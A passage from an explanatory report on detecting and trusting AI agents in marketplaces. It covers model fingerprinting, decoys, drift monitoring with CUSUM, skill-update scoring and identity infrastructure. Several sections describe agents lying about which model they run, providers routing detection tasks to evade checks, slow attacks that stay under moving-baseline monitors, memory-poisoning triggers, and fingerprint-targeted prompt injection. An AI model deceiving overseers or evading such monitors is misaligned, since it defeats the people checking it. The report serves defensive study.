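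For each model and harness, Wang and colleagues collected 15 reference fingerprints from 90 runs. LIDAR compares a new fingerprint with these references and gives less weight to differences that often occur between runs of the same model. For example, two extra test runs are strong evidence of a different model if the number of test runs rarely changes in the references, but weak evidence if it changes every time.

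LIDAR's first choice among 24 models was right 91.4% of the time with the OpenCode harness, 96.3% with mini-swe-agent and 98.9% with OpenHands. The best of three earlier methods scored between 67% and 81%. The mini-swe-agent result is the best guide to LIDAR's likely accuracy on a new harness, because Wang and colleagues chose the features and settings using only the other two, although they still collected separate references for mini-swe-agent. At 90 runs for each pairing of model and harness, covering 20 models in ten harnesses would take 18,000 runs.

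Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, used a narrower test. They told agents to copy an awkward string, such as an identifier with an invisible character in the middle, exactly into a tool call. Models split text into chunks called tokens, and different model families split the same string differently. Some splits make copying errors more likely. If a call contains a copying error, a strict tool rejects it, and the agent receives an error message and tries again.

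The first failure helps distinguish model families, but it can't distinguish Llama-3-8B from Llama-3-70B because they split text identically. When they try to repair the failure, the smaller model often cuts the string short and fails again, while the larger one more often rewrites the character in a form the tool accepts.

AgentTrace estimates how likely each model is to make a given repair after the previous one, then picks the model that best explains the whole sequence. Suppose model A responds to a formatting error by rewriting the character 70% of the time and model B does so 20% of the time. One such repair favours A by 3.5 to 1, and the same repair in three separate tests favours A by about 43 to 1.

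AgentTrace identified the right model 96.0% of the time with 50 test strings, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one. The order of the repairs mattered, since counting only how often each type occurred gave 77.0%. The study covered only six models, all now old, in one harness. Every trial with 50 strings used the same 50, so the 96.0% does not measure how much the result depends on the choice of strings.

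AgentTrace also needs strict tools and visible error messages. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software between the model and the tool could weaken the fingerprint by cleaning up malformed calls.

### Decoys that draw out evidence

A defender under attack sees only the requests that reach its own system. It cannot instruct the attacking agent or see the agent's tool calls. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues address this problem with decoy services that appear to hold valuable credentials. They design each decoy so that the agent must supply useful evidence to pursue those credentials. They call the method passive because the defender never instructs the agent, but the decoy design makes it closer to an active test than to the browser study.

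To open a session with one decoy, an agent must state which model it is running. It must then write short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it receives the credentials. A classifier counts the short sequences of letters in these texts and compares the counts with each model's average profile.

Attacking agents readily named their models, but many also gave false names. In one attack, an agent running Grok-4.6 named its model 123 times, using 69 different names. Pasquini and colleagues therefore used the first properly formed name that was not on a list of names often claimed falsely. This rule identified the model in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% when they simply used the first name given.

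Using declarations and writing style together, the classifier identified the correct model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of attacks on the two decoys that collected both. Most of that accuracy came from the declarations. Using writing style alone, it was right in 36% to 54% of attacks, depending on the decoy and on whether it had seen the task and harness before.

Writing style carried over between harnesses better than clicks and timings did. When the classifier had never seen an attacker's harness, its accuracy from writing style fell by only three or four percentage points, while accuracy from browser fingerprints fell to roughly chance. This is probably because a harness affects what a model can do and how long it takes more than it affects how the model writes.

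Pasquini and colleagues also built a decoy to identify the harness. It leaks three credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of a password or key before the model sees it, so the form in which a credential comes back helps identify the harness. The decoy also delays one response for 150 seconds to test when the harness times out, and checks whether requests arrive together or one at a time.

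These tests identified the correct harness, out of four, in 92% of attacks. In about half of those cases, the evidence only weakly favoured one harness, because the model could have produced the same behaviour without it. The result for Claude Code is also hard to interpret because only Claude Opus 5 ran in it, so the model and harness always appeared together. A marketplace could identify an agent's harness first and then use the matching model references, but none of the four studies tests the two steps together.

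### What happens when an agent lies

A model can't be reliably identified from its own declarations if it has been told to lie. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of identification by declaration fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Both writing-style figures are much higher than those in the main experiment, probably because this one covered fewer models and a single task that the classifier had already seen.

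The researchers then accepted a declared name only if they had a writing profile for that model, and otherwise relied on writing style. This raised combined accuracy under deception from 8% to 79%. But all three false names belonged to models without a profile, and an attacker could get round the check by naming a model that has one. It would be safer to compare the declared name with the writing and treat a mismatch as suspicious, although many mismatches would be the classifier's mistakes if its accuracy were the same as in the main experiment.

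Zhao and colleagues told five models to claim to be GPT-4o, and AgentTrace still reached its 96.0% accuracy. A writing-style classifier reached only 29.6%. The agents in these tests mostly produced short, structured tool calls, whereas agents had to write whole paragraphs for the decoys, which would explain the apparent conflict between the two results.

LIDAR also remained accurate when models were told to conceal or change their identity. In a test of six models, its accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% in mini-swe-agent.

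In all these tests the agents gave false names but did not try to act like another model. Wang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a study showing that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, but they did not test LIDAR against such imitation. Even more simply, a dishonest provider that can recognise LIDAR's tasks could send those to the model it advertises and everything else to a cheaper one. Wang and colleagues state that their tests do not cover this either.

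### Models that are not on the list

The results so far mostly come from closed-set identification, in which every session belongs to a model enrolled in the classifier. The classifier must name one of these models, so it misidentifies any new one. Open-set identification also allows the answer "unknown". An open marketplace needs this option because sellers can use newly released models or train their own.

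Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the detector by leaving out one model at a time. They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random session from an unlisted model as more unfamiliar than a random session from a listed one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Most models had an AUROC above 0.60, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, 0.84 on one set of Wikipedia questions. If the detector's scores for listed and unlisted sessions follow bell curves of equal width, and the marketplace accepts false alarms on 10% of listed sessions, the detector would catch about 18% of unlisted sessions at an AUROC of 0.60 and about 55% at 0.84.

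Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify overall once enrolled, but it was hard to recognise as new on three of the four task sets. When left out of enrolment, it scored below 0.5 on those sets, meaning the detector rated its sessions as more familiar than those of the enrolled models.

LIDAR did better in its open-set test, but its accuracy still dropped. Wang and colleagues enrolled 16 models and tested the method on those and four others. LIDAR correctly named 71% to 76% of fingerprints from enrolled models, and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those from the other four. With OpenHands, correct identification fell from 98.9% to 71%, even though there were fewer models to choose from.

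All four unlisted models came from families that LIDAR had already enrolled, which probably made them harder to reject than completely unfamiliar models. However, the researchers had also trained the detector on four other unlisted models from the same families. A marketplace could not do this for a model from a new developer.

An identification is less reliable when a larger share of agents use unlisted models, just as a scanner's warning is less reliable when a smaller share of skills are malicious. The table gives the highest share of LIDAR's identifications that could be correct, based on its average rates for OpenCode and OpenHands and on a stricter setting that Wang and colleagues also tested. The true shares would be lower because LIDAR also mistakes some enrolled models for others.

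| Share of agents using unlisted models | Standard setting (names 73% of enrolled correctly, accepts 13% of unlisted) | Stricter setting (names 59% of enrolled correctly, accepts 2.5% of unlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 85% | 96% |
| 90% | 38% | 72% |

The stricter setting makes an identification more reliable, but about two in five fingerprints from enrolled models are not matched to the correct model. The false acceptance rates were measured on only four unlisted models, so a marketplace should not rely on them heavily.

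Enrolling more models leaves fewer unlisted, but makes it harder to tell the enrolled ones apart. In the browser study, macro-F1 on one set of Wikipedia questions fell from 0.97 with two candidate models to 0.78 with 14.

AgentTrace could be particularly prone to misidentifying unlisted models. Zhao and colleagues chose strings that GPT-4o usually copies correctly and the other five models often do not. An unlisted model that also copied them correctly would probably be mistaken for GPT-4o, but Zhao and colleagues did not test any unlisted models.

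Declarations avoid the problem because an agent can name a model that nobody has enrolled. In an early live deployment, one of Pasquini and colleagues' decoys identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in their study. Nobody could confirm this, and an agent told to lie could have produced the same record.

### What a marketplace could use

| Study | What the observer must see | What it identifies | Result on a fixed list | Tested on unlisted models? | Tested on impostors? |
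|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Clicks, keys and timings on a web page | Model, in a known harness | 73–79% macro-F1, 14 models | Yes, AUROC mostly above 0.60 | No, only delays and standard instructions |
| Wang and colleagues | Tool calls, results and file changes | Model, in a known harness | 91–99%, 24 models | Yes, 12–15% wrongly accepted | Hidden or altered names |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tool calls and error messages | Model, in one harness | 96%, 6 models | No | False claims to be GPT-4o |
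| Pasquini and colleagues | Requests and text sent to a decoy | Model or harness | 90–92%, 15 models; 92%, 4 harnesses | No controlled test | False names |

LIDAR has the highest accuracy on a long list, but requires the observer to run the harness on its own machine. A customer who rents a model from a stranger can do this, but a marketplace checking a hired agent can't, because the agent's harness runs on the seller's machine. AgentTrace could work if the hired agent had to use a tool that the marketplace provided, since the marketplace would then see each failed call and the next attempt.

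The evidence that decoys collect is the most similar to the evidence a marketplace already has. For example, a marketplace could ask every new agent for a written work plan and compare its style with that of known models. At 36% to 54% accuracy, this comparison could help the marketplace decide which agents to examine more closely, but it would be a poor reason to ban one.

Even a perfect result would reveal little about who is behind an agent, because thousands of honest sellers may use the same model and harness as an attacker. To recognise a banned attacker who returns, or notice that a trusted agent has changed, a marketplace needs a profile of the particular agent, which none of the four studies tried to build.

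### How fingerprints can help attackers

A hostile seller can use the same methods to choose its victims. When the furniture shop's agent visits the seller's page, a script there can record its clicks and timings without the agent detecting it. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that different prompt injections work on different models. Once the seller has identified the model, it can choose an attack known to work on that model rather than risk discovery by trying many.

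The seller can also hide the attack from everyone else. If the page shows hostile instructions to only one model, a marketplace that checks the page with an agent running a different model will find nothing wrong. Checking each page with several models and harnesses would make the attack harder to hide, but would cost more. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe another attack, in which the page makes an expensive model do needless work to run up its owner's bill.

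The researchers did not carry out any of these attacks, so their study does not show how much fingerprinting would raise an attacker's success rate. But attackers can tolerate more mistakes than a marketplace can. A hostile seller that misidentifies a visitor usually loses only one opportunity to attack, while a marketplace that misidentifies a seller may ban an honest business. A customer's agent can add random delays or follow a standard browsing procedure, but neither protects it for long from a seller that retrains its classifier.

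## Can a fingerprint expose a banned attacker who returns, or a trusted agent that has changed?

A fingerprint can't show on its own that a newcomer is a banned attacker, because many honest agents run the same model and harness. It is better at showing that a trusted agent has changed, since the marketplace can compare the agent with its own past behaviour. But most changes are honest updates, a patient attacker can change slowly enough to avoid an alarm, and a fingerprint can't detect hostile behaviour that hasn't begun.

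### Why a match does not identify a returning attacker

Suppose a banned attacker returns under a new name among 10,000 honest newcomers, 5% of whom use the same model and harness as the attacker. A fingerprint that identified this configuration perfectly would match the attacker and 500 honest newcomers, so only one match in 501 would be correct. A fingerprint that recognised the configuration 90% of the time and wrongly matched 5% of agents with other configurations would match about 925 honest newcomers and miss the attacker one time in ten.

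A banned attacker who returns may not be among the fingerprint matches. In tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, changing the harness alone made browser fingerprints perform at roughly chance level, and an attacker can change the model too.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests model fingerprints as one possible basis for counting agents as distinct entities, alongside operators' attestations and stakes. A model fingerprint alone could not distinguish copies of an agent, because they all have the same one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study, describes an imagined network intrusion in which investigators learn from the logs that the intruder was a version of Claude, but still have to find out who sent it.

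A ban has little force without a lasting link to the principal. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national identity system they have built for agents in China. They concede that because the system hides principals from platforms, platforms "cannot ban a principal", who can register new agents, and cannot see repeat offending.

### Narrowing the match with other evidence

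A marketplace can combine the fingerprint with other clues. Suppose 2% of honest newcomers received their first funds from the same account as the banned agent, and 10% registered within a day of the ban. If these clues were independent of each other and of the fingerprint, only 500 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1 honest newcomer would match on all three. An attacker who matched on all three would be one of two suspects instead of 501.

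In practice, the clues often occur together for innocent reasons. A hosting company might give its customers the same model and harness, pay their registration fees and register them in batches. If 30 of the 500 honest matches were customers of the company the attacker used, all 30 could match on every clue.

Xiong and colleagues found platforms that work partly like this on ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents. On the Base blockchain, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Across three blockchains, they linked 9,726 agents, or 5.6% of all registrations, to seven such platforms. Registration timing is also a weak clue on Ethereum, where 48% of agents registered in batches.

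Similar listings are also weak evidence that agents share an operator. The 98,702 agents with usable descriptions shared only 14,530 distinct texts. On BNB Smart Chain, two templates covered 85% of the agents with descriptions, although the top 1% of wallets owned only 12% of agents. The text alone doesn't show whether many customers used the same platform's template or one party spread its agents over many wallets.

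Linked activity is another clue, and *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) proposes grouping agents that have nearly the same endorsers. Its measure is based on the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of endorsers two agents share divided by the number who endorse at least one of them. If two agents have ten endorsers each and share nine, the coefficient is 9/11, or 0.82, which is above the proposed threshold of 0.8. If they share eight, it is 8/12, or 0.67, so an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it by changing one endorser. The paper leaves open how well the threshold would work under attack.

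An attacker can also avoid the other clues by funding the new agent from a different account or using an identity registered long before the ban. Shared evidence is therefore most likely to expose careless attackers, and its absence does not show that a new agent is unconnected to a banned one.

### Attempts to link AI agents by behaviour

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents with a common operator on Moltbook, a social network for agents. It used four signals: identical posts or comments under different names, activity at the same times, numbered variants of one name, and agents that replied to their own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one signal, but only 20 showed three or more.

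These figures are counts of signals, not of confirmed operators. An agent's reply to its own post is not even a sign of a hidden partner. The method may also miss many linked agents, since Moltbook's owners had an estimated average of 88 agent accounts each.

The timing of comments can provide a sharper test. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of all comments in the first observation period. It measured the gaps between their comments on 877 posts where at least two of them had commented. These gaps should vary widely if the accounts are independent, but stay close to a fixed interval if one script is working through several of them. However, agents with separate owners could also produce regular gaps if they were set to check for new posts on the same schedule.

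*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides data for testing such methods, covering 11,874 Moltbook agents over 30 days. It records an episode of coordination when enough different agents act on the same post or comment within a short time. 98.33% of these episodes lasted less than a day. The researchers warn that their labels are not confirmed cases and that coordination can be harmless, as when members of a fan community respond to the same news.

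They also warn against splitting the data at random into training and test sets, because records of the same event could end up in both. A classifier could then recognise the test records from details of that event, without learning anything that would help with the next one. A marketplace should train on earlier periods and test on later ones.

There is related work on blockchain wallets. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) turns each wallet's history into a sequence of coded actions and measures how well two histories compress together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of history *x*, the usual formula for this distance is

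(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

If two histories each compress to 100 kilobytes and the pair compresses to 120, most of the second repeats patterns in the first, and the distance is 0.2. At 190 kilobytes for the pair, the distance would be 0.9. The method works even if the wallets have never paid each other, but it only produces candidates for investigation.

Some doubt would remain even with more data. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) notes that independent observers can produce identical reports, while one party can rewrite a single observation until the versions look unrelated. It proves that no method using only the reports can always distinguish these cases. The same reasoning applies to agents whose owners happened to make the same choices.

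A marketplace could measure its accuracy by running test agents, banning some and bringing them back under new names. It would need to record how many it recognised and how many honest newcomers it wrongly linked to a ban.

### Asking the company that runs the model

The company that hosts an agent's model often has better evidence, because it records which customer account made each request. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorised investigator place a distinctive marker, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, in something the agent will read, then ask the company to search a short period of its logs for that marker. A match identifies the customer account.

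Because an attacker can remove obvious codes before the text reaches the model, Chocron and colleagues also use markers that are part of the text's meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. Removing those would remove information the agent needs for its task.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why investigators might need behavioural fingerprints. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the traffic did not show that it came from OpenAI. According to Chocron and colleagues, the link emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

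A marketplace could catch a returning attacker only if it had traced the banned agent's account while the logs still existed, and then traced the newcomer's. The attacker can defeat the comparison by opening another account. The method also does not cover agents whose models run entirely on machines their owners control.

### Detecting a change in a trusted agent

To detect a change in an agent, the marketplace needs a baseline of how the agent normally behaves, a measure of how far its behaviour on each new task is from that baseline, and a threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

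Suppose the purchasing agent opened an average of 20 catalogue pages per order during enrolment, with a standard deviation of 4. The distance *z* for a new order is the number of pages minus 20, divided by 4. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small departures that would mean little on their own:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − 0.5).

*S*ₜ is the running total after order *t*. The 0.5 allows for ordinary variation, and the total never falls below zero. The marketplace raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5. The table starts with the total at zero, just after the agent begins to open more pages.

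| Order | Pages opened | Distance *z* | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 26 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 27 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 25 | 1.25 | 4.50 |
| 8 | 26 | 1.50 | 5.50 (alarm) |

Every order is within two standard deviations of the baseline, so a rule that looked for one extreme order would have missed the change.

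The next table shows the trade-off at different thresholds. It assumes that orders are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the test detects only increases. The last column is for a marketplace with 10,000 unchanged agents, each completing 20 orders a day.

| Alarm threshold | Average orders between false alarms, per agent | Average orders to detect a rise of one standard deviation | False alarms per day across the marketplace |
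|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 590 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 210 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 10 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.2 |

Raising the threshold makes false alarms far rarer, while the detection delay grows slowly. But even a delay of eight orders is too long if the agent can steal everything in one order. The test is better suited to gradual harm, such as an agent that starts favouring a supplier who pays it.

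The false-alarm figures also depend on an accurate baseline. With only 30 orders in the baseline, the estimated average would typically be off by about 0.7 pages. If the estimate were 0.7 pages too low, a threshold of 5 would produce a false alarm about every 225 orders instead of every 940. Checking more kinds of behaviour also adds false alarms.

Language models may behave less regularly than the calculation assumes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM test caught only 6 of 18 conversations with deliberate drift on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. A simpler threshold rule, using a different measure, caught 11 and 16 but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 stable conversations. The samples are small and the task differs from marketplace work, but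 a marketplace should not expect to reuse one alarm rule for every model.

### Honest updates and slow attackers

An alarm shows that an agent's behaviour has changed, but doesn't prove that anyone has compromised it. A better model may change how many pages the agent opens, how quickly it works and how it words its messages. New tools, stored memories and different customers can have similar effects.

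Suppose that in one month, each of 10,000 honest agents receives one noticeable update and attackers compromise five agents. If every change triggers an alarm, only about one alarm in 2,000 comes from an attack. If developers announce 95% of honest updates in advance, the marketplace can set those alarms aside and investigate the other 505, of which about 1% are attacks. An attacker who controls the developer's account could announce a false update, so each announced update still needs some checking.

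A marketplace could instead update the baseline as the agent changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed and moving baselines in a simulation of five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. As the agents learned the new answers, a fixed baseline caused repeated false alarms, which a baseline drawn from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided.

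The researchers then made one agent hostile. From step 400, it replaced a growing share of its answers with a set phrase, up to 75%. The change stood out clearly against the moving baseline when it took ten steps. When it took 800, the baseline moved with the attack and the results stayed largely within the normal range. The honest agents partly recovered from the fast attack, but the slow one left them less accurate in the long run.

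The purchasing agent could use the same tactic. Suppose it raises the average number of pages it opens by 0.02 with each order, and the marketplace uses the last 100 orders as its baseline. The baseline stays about one page behind the current average, or 0.25 standard deviations, which is within the CUSUM allowance of 0.5. After 1,000 orders the agent opens an average of 40 pages instead of 20, but the baseline is still only about one page behind. With a fixed baseline, the test would usually raise an alarm within about 150 orders.

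Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a slow enough attack can avoid detection by a moving baseline. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all honest learning and catch every attacker. Their charts follow a whole group of agents and do not identify the hostile one. Monitoring each agent separately would involve the same trade-off and many more chances of a false alarm.

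A marketplace could reduce the problem by keeping a fixed baseline and replacing it only after reviewing an update. It should also keep the old baselines, so that a series of small approved changes cannot add up to a large one unnoticed.

### Scoring updates to a skill

A marketplace can compare an installed skill's files before and after an update instead of waiting for behaviour to change. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) tested whether a program could tell if an edit made a skill more likely to seek sensitive data.

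The method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It embeds the old and new versions of the skill's main file, subtracts the old list from the new one and scales the difference to a standard length. It then fits a linear model to find which direction of change goes with seeking more data. A positive score means the edit moved the skill in that direction.

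This example uses two numbers instead of the model's 4,096. If the old version is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.8, 0.6), the difference is (−0.2, 0.6), which becomes (−0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length 1. If the learned weights are 0.1 and 0.4, and the model adds no constant, the score is 0.1 × (−0.32) + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.35.

Leshin and colleagues collected 63 public skills and altered each one to clearly seek more data or protect it better. They altered five skills both ways, which made 68 pairs of original and altered versions. They tested each pair with a model trained on the other 67. The method correctly identified the direction of the change in 62 pairs (91.2%), and its six mistakes all had scores close to zero. Its ranking of the edits by severity also agreed well with the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

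Keyword rules were right in only 63.2% of cases, partly because no rule matched in 14 of them. GPT-5.4 was right in every case. Leshin and colleagues argue that their method is still useful for frequent checks because it is fast and always gives the same edit the same score.

The results cover only one trait, and the researchers wrote the edits to change that trait clearly. Most real updates do not affect it, so the 91.2% is weak evidence of how many harmless updates the method would flag. When the researchers ran the system on their own agent, the highest-scoring update added ways to log in to and set up other machines, which was worth reviewing but was not an attack.

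An attacker could also avoid the check. The study scores only a skill's main file, but the attacker in the skills.sh campaign hid the instructions in a secondary document. Because the score reflects the overall direction of an edit, a large harmless rewrite might mask one malicious line. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not address an adversary who supplies fake files or hides real ones. The seller of a hired agent would have to provide the files, so a hostile seller could do either.

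### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

An agent can carry a hostile instruction for weeks without acting on it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document, read during a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with "no detectable anomaly" at either point. The survey also cites MINJA, an attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries with a success rate of 98.2%.

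If the instruction has no effect before its trigger, the agent looks honest until then, like a patient attacker before a planned theft. A longer record or a better classifier would not help detect it earlier, because the agent's behaviour has not yet changed.

A marketplace can try to set off the trigger with test jobs. If one job in 10,000 contains the trigger, 1,000 random test jobs have only a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 jobs. An attacker can choose a much rarer trigger, such as a particular customer's name or an order above a certain value. Inspecting the agent's memory and skill files may reveal the instruction earlier, but a marketplace cannot read them on a hired agent's machine.

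Chu reviewed 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or wait for a trigger. One person classified the papers, so the exact counts in the survey are uncertain. Without such benchmarks, a marketplace has little evidence for judging a vendor's claim that its product catches dormant attacks.

### The privacy cost of constant observation

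The records used to detect a change in an agent also expose its customers' business. Page requests can show which products a firm plans to buy, and messages may contain prices, names and addresses. A marketplace that stores all these records becomes a target for thieves.

Records of an agent can reveal its principal even when they don't name the principal. If an agent uses the same public identifier everywhere, He and colleagues explain, services can combine their records of it into a profile. The profile names only the agent, but the agent's work may reveal its principal, for example if it books one household's appointments or trades one firm's inventory. The researchers accept that no identity system can prevent this.

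A system that groups agents by owner to catch returning attackers would also link agents that a person may have good reasons to keep separate, such as one used for work and another for medical appointments. Tracing agents through model companies also reduces privacy, because the companies must keep the text of customers' requests long enough to search it.

Detecting a change in a trusted agent can require much less stored data than recognising a returning attacker. The CUSUM test needs only the baseline average, standard deviation and running total for each measure, so the marketplace could delete the underlying records once customers' time to complain has passed. To recognise returning attackers, it must keep profiles of banned agents and compare every newcomer with them. Counts and timings reveal less about customers than messages do, but a marketplace that discards the messages loses writing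 style, the evidence that a new harness affects least.

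## Should a marketplace rely on behaviour, verified identity or money at stake?

A marketplace should combine behaviour, verified identity and money at stake, because each leaves a gap that another can partly cover. An attacker can build a good record before a theft, a verified seller can still be dishonest, and a stake deters only people who expect to lose more than they would gain by cheating. Exposure limits cap the damage whatever an agent's principal intends, so the marketplace should set these limits first, then use behaviour, identity and stakes to decide how far to raise them.

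### Six ways to establish trust

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts the trust mechanisms in agent protocols into six models. It calls an agent's description of itself a "claim" and a signed credential a "brief".

| Model | What a buyer relies on | Main weakness in an open marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's own listing | The seller can lie |
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | The issuer may be careless, and the credential can outlast good behaviour |
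| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent ran or did | An agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful instruction |
| Stake | A deposit the agent can lose | A theft may be worth more than the deposit |
| Reputation | Ratings and past results | An attacker can fake a record, or earn one and then exploit it |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Honest agents can do less, and hostile ones can misuse whatever remains |

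Hu and Rong conclude that no single trust model is enough. They would require proofs and stakes for actions that could do serious harm, and use credentials to establish identity. They would use reputation to help rank eligible agents, but never to exempt one from a safety check. They reached this conclusion by comparing designs and ran no experiments to test it.

Their blueprint has four tiers. Agents in the lowest tier only read public information or produce drafts, and their descriptions of themselves are enough. The second tier allows small, reversible payments backed by small refundable deposits. The third requires technical proof for each consequential action and a stake matched to the worst possible loss. The fourth, for life-critical work, also requires human approval and organisational insurance. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* similarly makes security "proportional to value at risk", for tasks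 ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis.

These tiers depend mainly on the action, whereas the purchasing agent's trust levels depend on its record. A marketplace can use both. After 3,000 clean orders the agent may spend more, but it should still need a customer's approval to change the bank details on an account.

### Judging agents by conduct

A marketplace that judges conduct can admit sellers who have no money or official documents. It can also assess work that no certificate covers, such as whether a translation reads well. Ratings may expose some security weaknesses too, since an agent that repeatedly falls for prompt injections is likely to draw complaints.

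Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute object that this evidence is easy to manipulate. They argue that a marketplace has no other evidence to judge by in an open environment without trustworthy infrastructure.

Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another experiment, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Both results concern what agents infer from conversation, which is weaker evidence than a record of delivered goods, but they suggest that a marketplace should not let agents vouch for strangers on the basis of conversation. Reid and colleagues also warn that language models tend to give too much weight to praise when they summarise reputations.

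### Treating every agent as hostile

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend controls that assume every counterparty may be hostile. An organisation can restrict its own agent to a narrow job, or let it work more widely through infrastructure the organisation trusts. Its policy should state which strangers the agent may deal with, how much it may risk, what checks come first and when it must withdraw. They also recommend hard limits on how fast an agent acts and how much it consumes in total. The organisation should quarantine anything in a remote tool's output that looks like an instruction.

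These controls work even when an attacker has a perfect record, but they never let honest agents earn more freedom. If the purchasing agent stayed limited to $1 an order, the furniture shop would have to approve nearly every purchase and would gain little from hiring the agent.

Exposure limits let a marketplace use a record without fully believing it. Even if an attacker fakes all 300 orders that the purchasing agent needs for level 3, the agent can have at most $1,000 in open orders, so the marketplace knows the largest direct payment loss in advance. The objection from Reid and colleagues still matters because it concerns how cheaply the attacker can reach that limit.

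The attack could be very cheap. Each order must be worth at least half the agent's current limit, so the attacker needs 30 orders of $0.50 and 270 of $5, or $1,365 in total. If it controls the customers and suppliers, it gets this money back minus the marketplace's charges. At 5%, it would pay about $68 for access to $1,000. No customer may account for more than a tenth of the orders, but the attacker can satisfy that rule with ten fake customers. The marketplace has to know whether customers are independent, and it cannot establish that from their conduct alone.

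### Tying each agent to its principal

When a marketplace knows an agent's principal, it can ban the principal instead of one easily replaced agent, and cap the combined exposure of all that principal's agents. Victims also have someone to sue. *SoK* proposes that people prove their legal identity when they deploy a financial agent. A wallet address does not prove identity, because a valid signature shows only that someone holds the key. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour.

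Payment companies already identify some agents. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant and the banks on both sides of a purchase see that an agent made it with the cardholder's authority.

But an identifiable seller can still be dishonest, and a criminal can use a stolen identity or a shell company. Someone trustworthy also has to issue the identities. *Trust Without Trusting* objects that SAGA relies on a central provider to enforce the rules, and an open network has no such party. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that people who host agents themselves have no comparable issuer. Websites had a similar problem with security certificates until Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically, but no equivalent service exists for agents.

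### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a system in which each organisation runs a certificate authority that issues certificates only to its own agents, so there is no central issuer. Before two organisations deal with each other, they exchange the public keys of these authorities. An agent signs each request with its private key and attaches a certificate naming its organisation and role.

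The organisation can also certify the agent's approved model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt (its standing instructions). Each request must then carry a signed report of what the agent is running now, which the recipient compares with the approved record. This check is needed because someone can swap an agent's model or rewrite its instructions without changing its key. A marketplace could use the same comparison to detect unannounced updates to hired agents.

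Other rules apply while the agent works. For example, an agent cannot change another organisation's records, and nobody can submit the same transaction twice. A signed log records each permitted action.

Nguyen and Husain tested 14 kinds of attack in a simulation with five models, most of them old. They used five wordings of each attack and three repetitions. The share of attempts stopped rose from 43% with no defence to 84% with every check on. Some attempts were stopped even with no defence because models sometimes refused to do harm. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them (92% and 91%).

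| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone edits the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| An outsider has no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Data contains a hidden instruction (prompt injection) | 51% | 52% |
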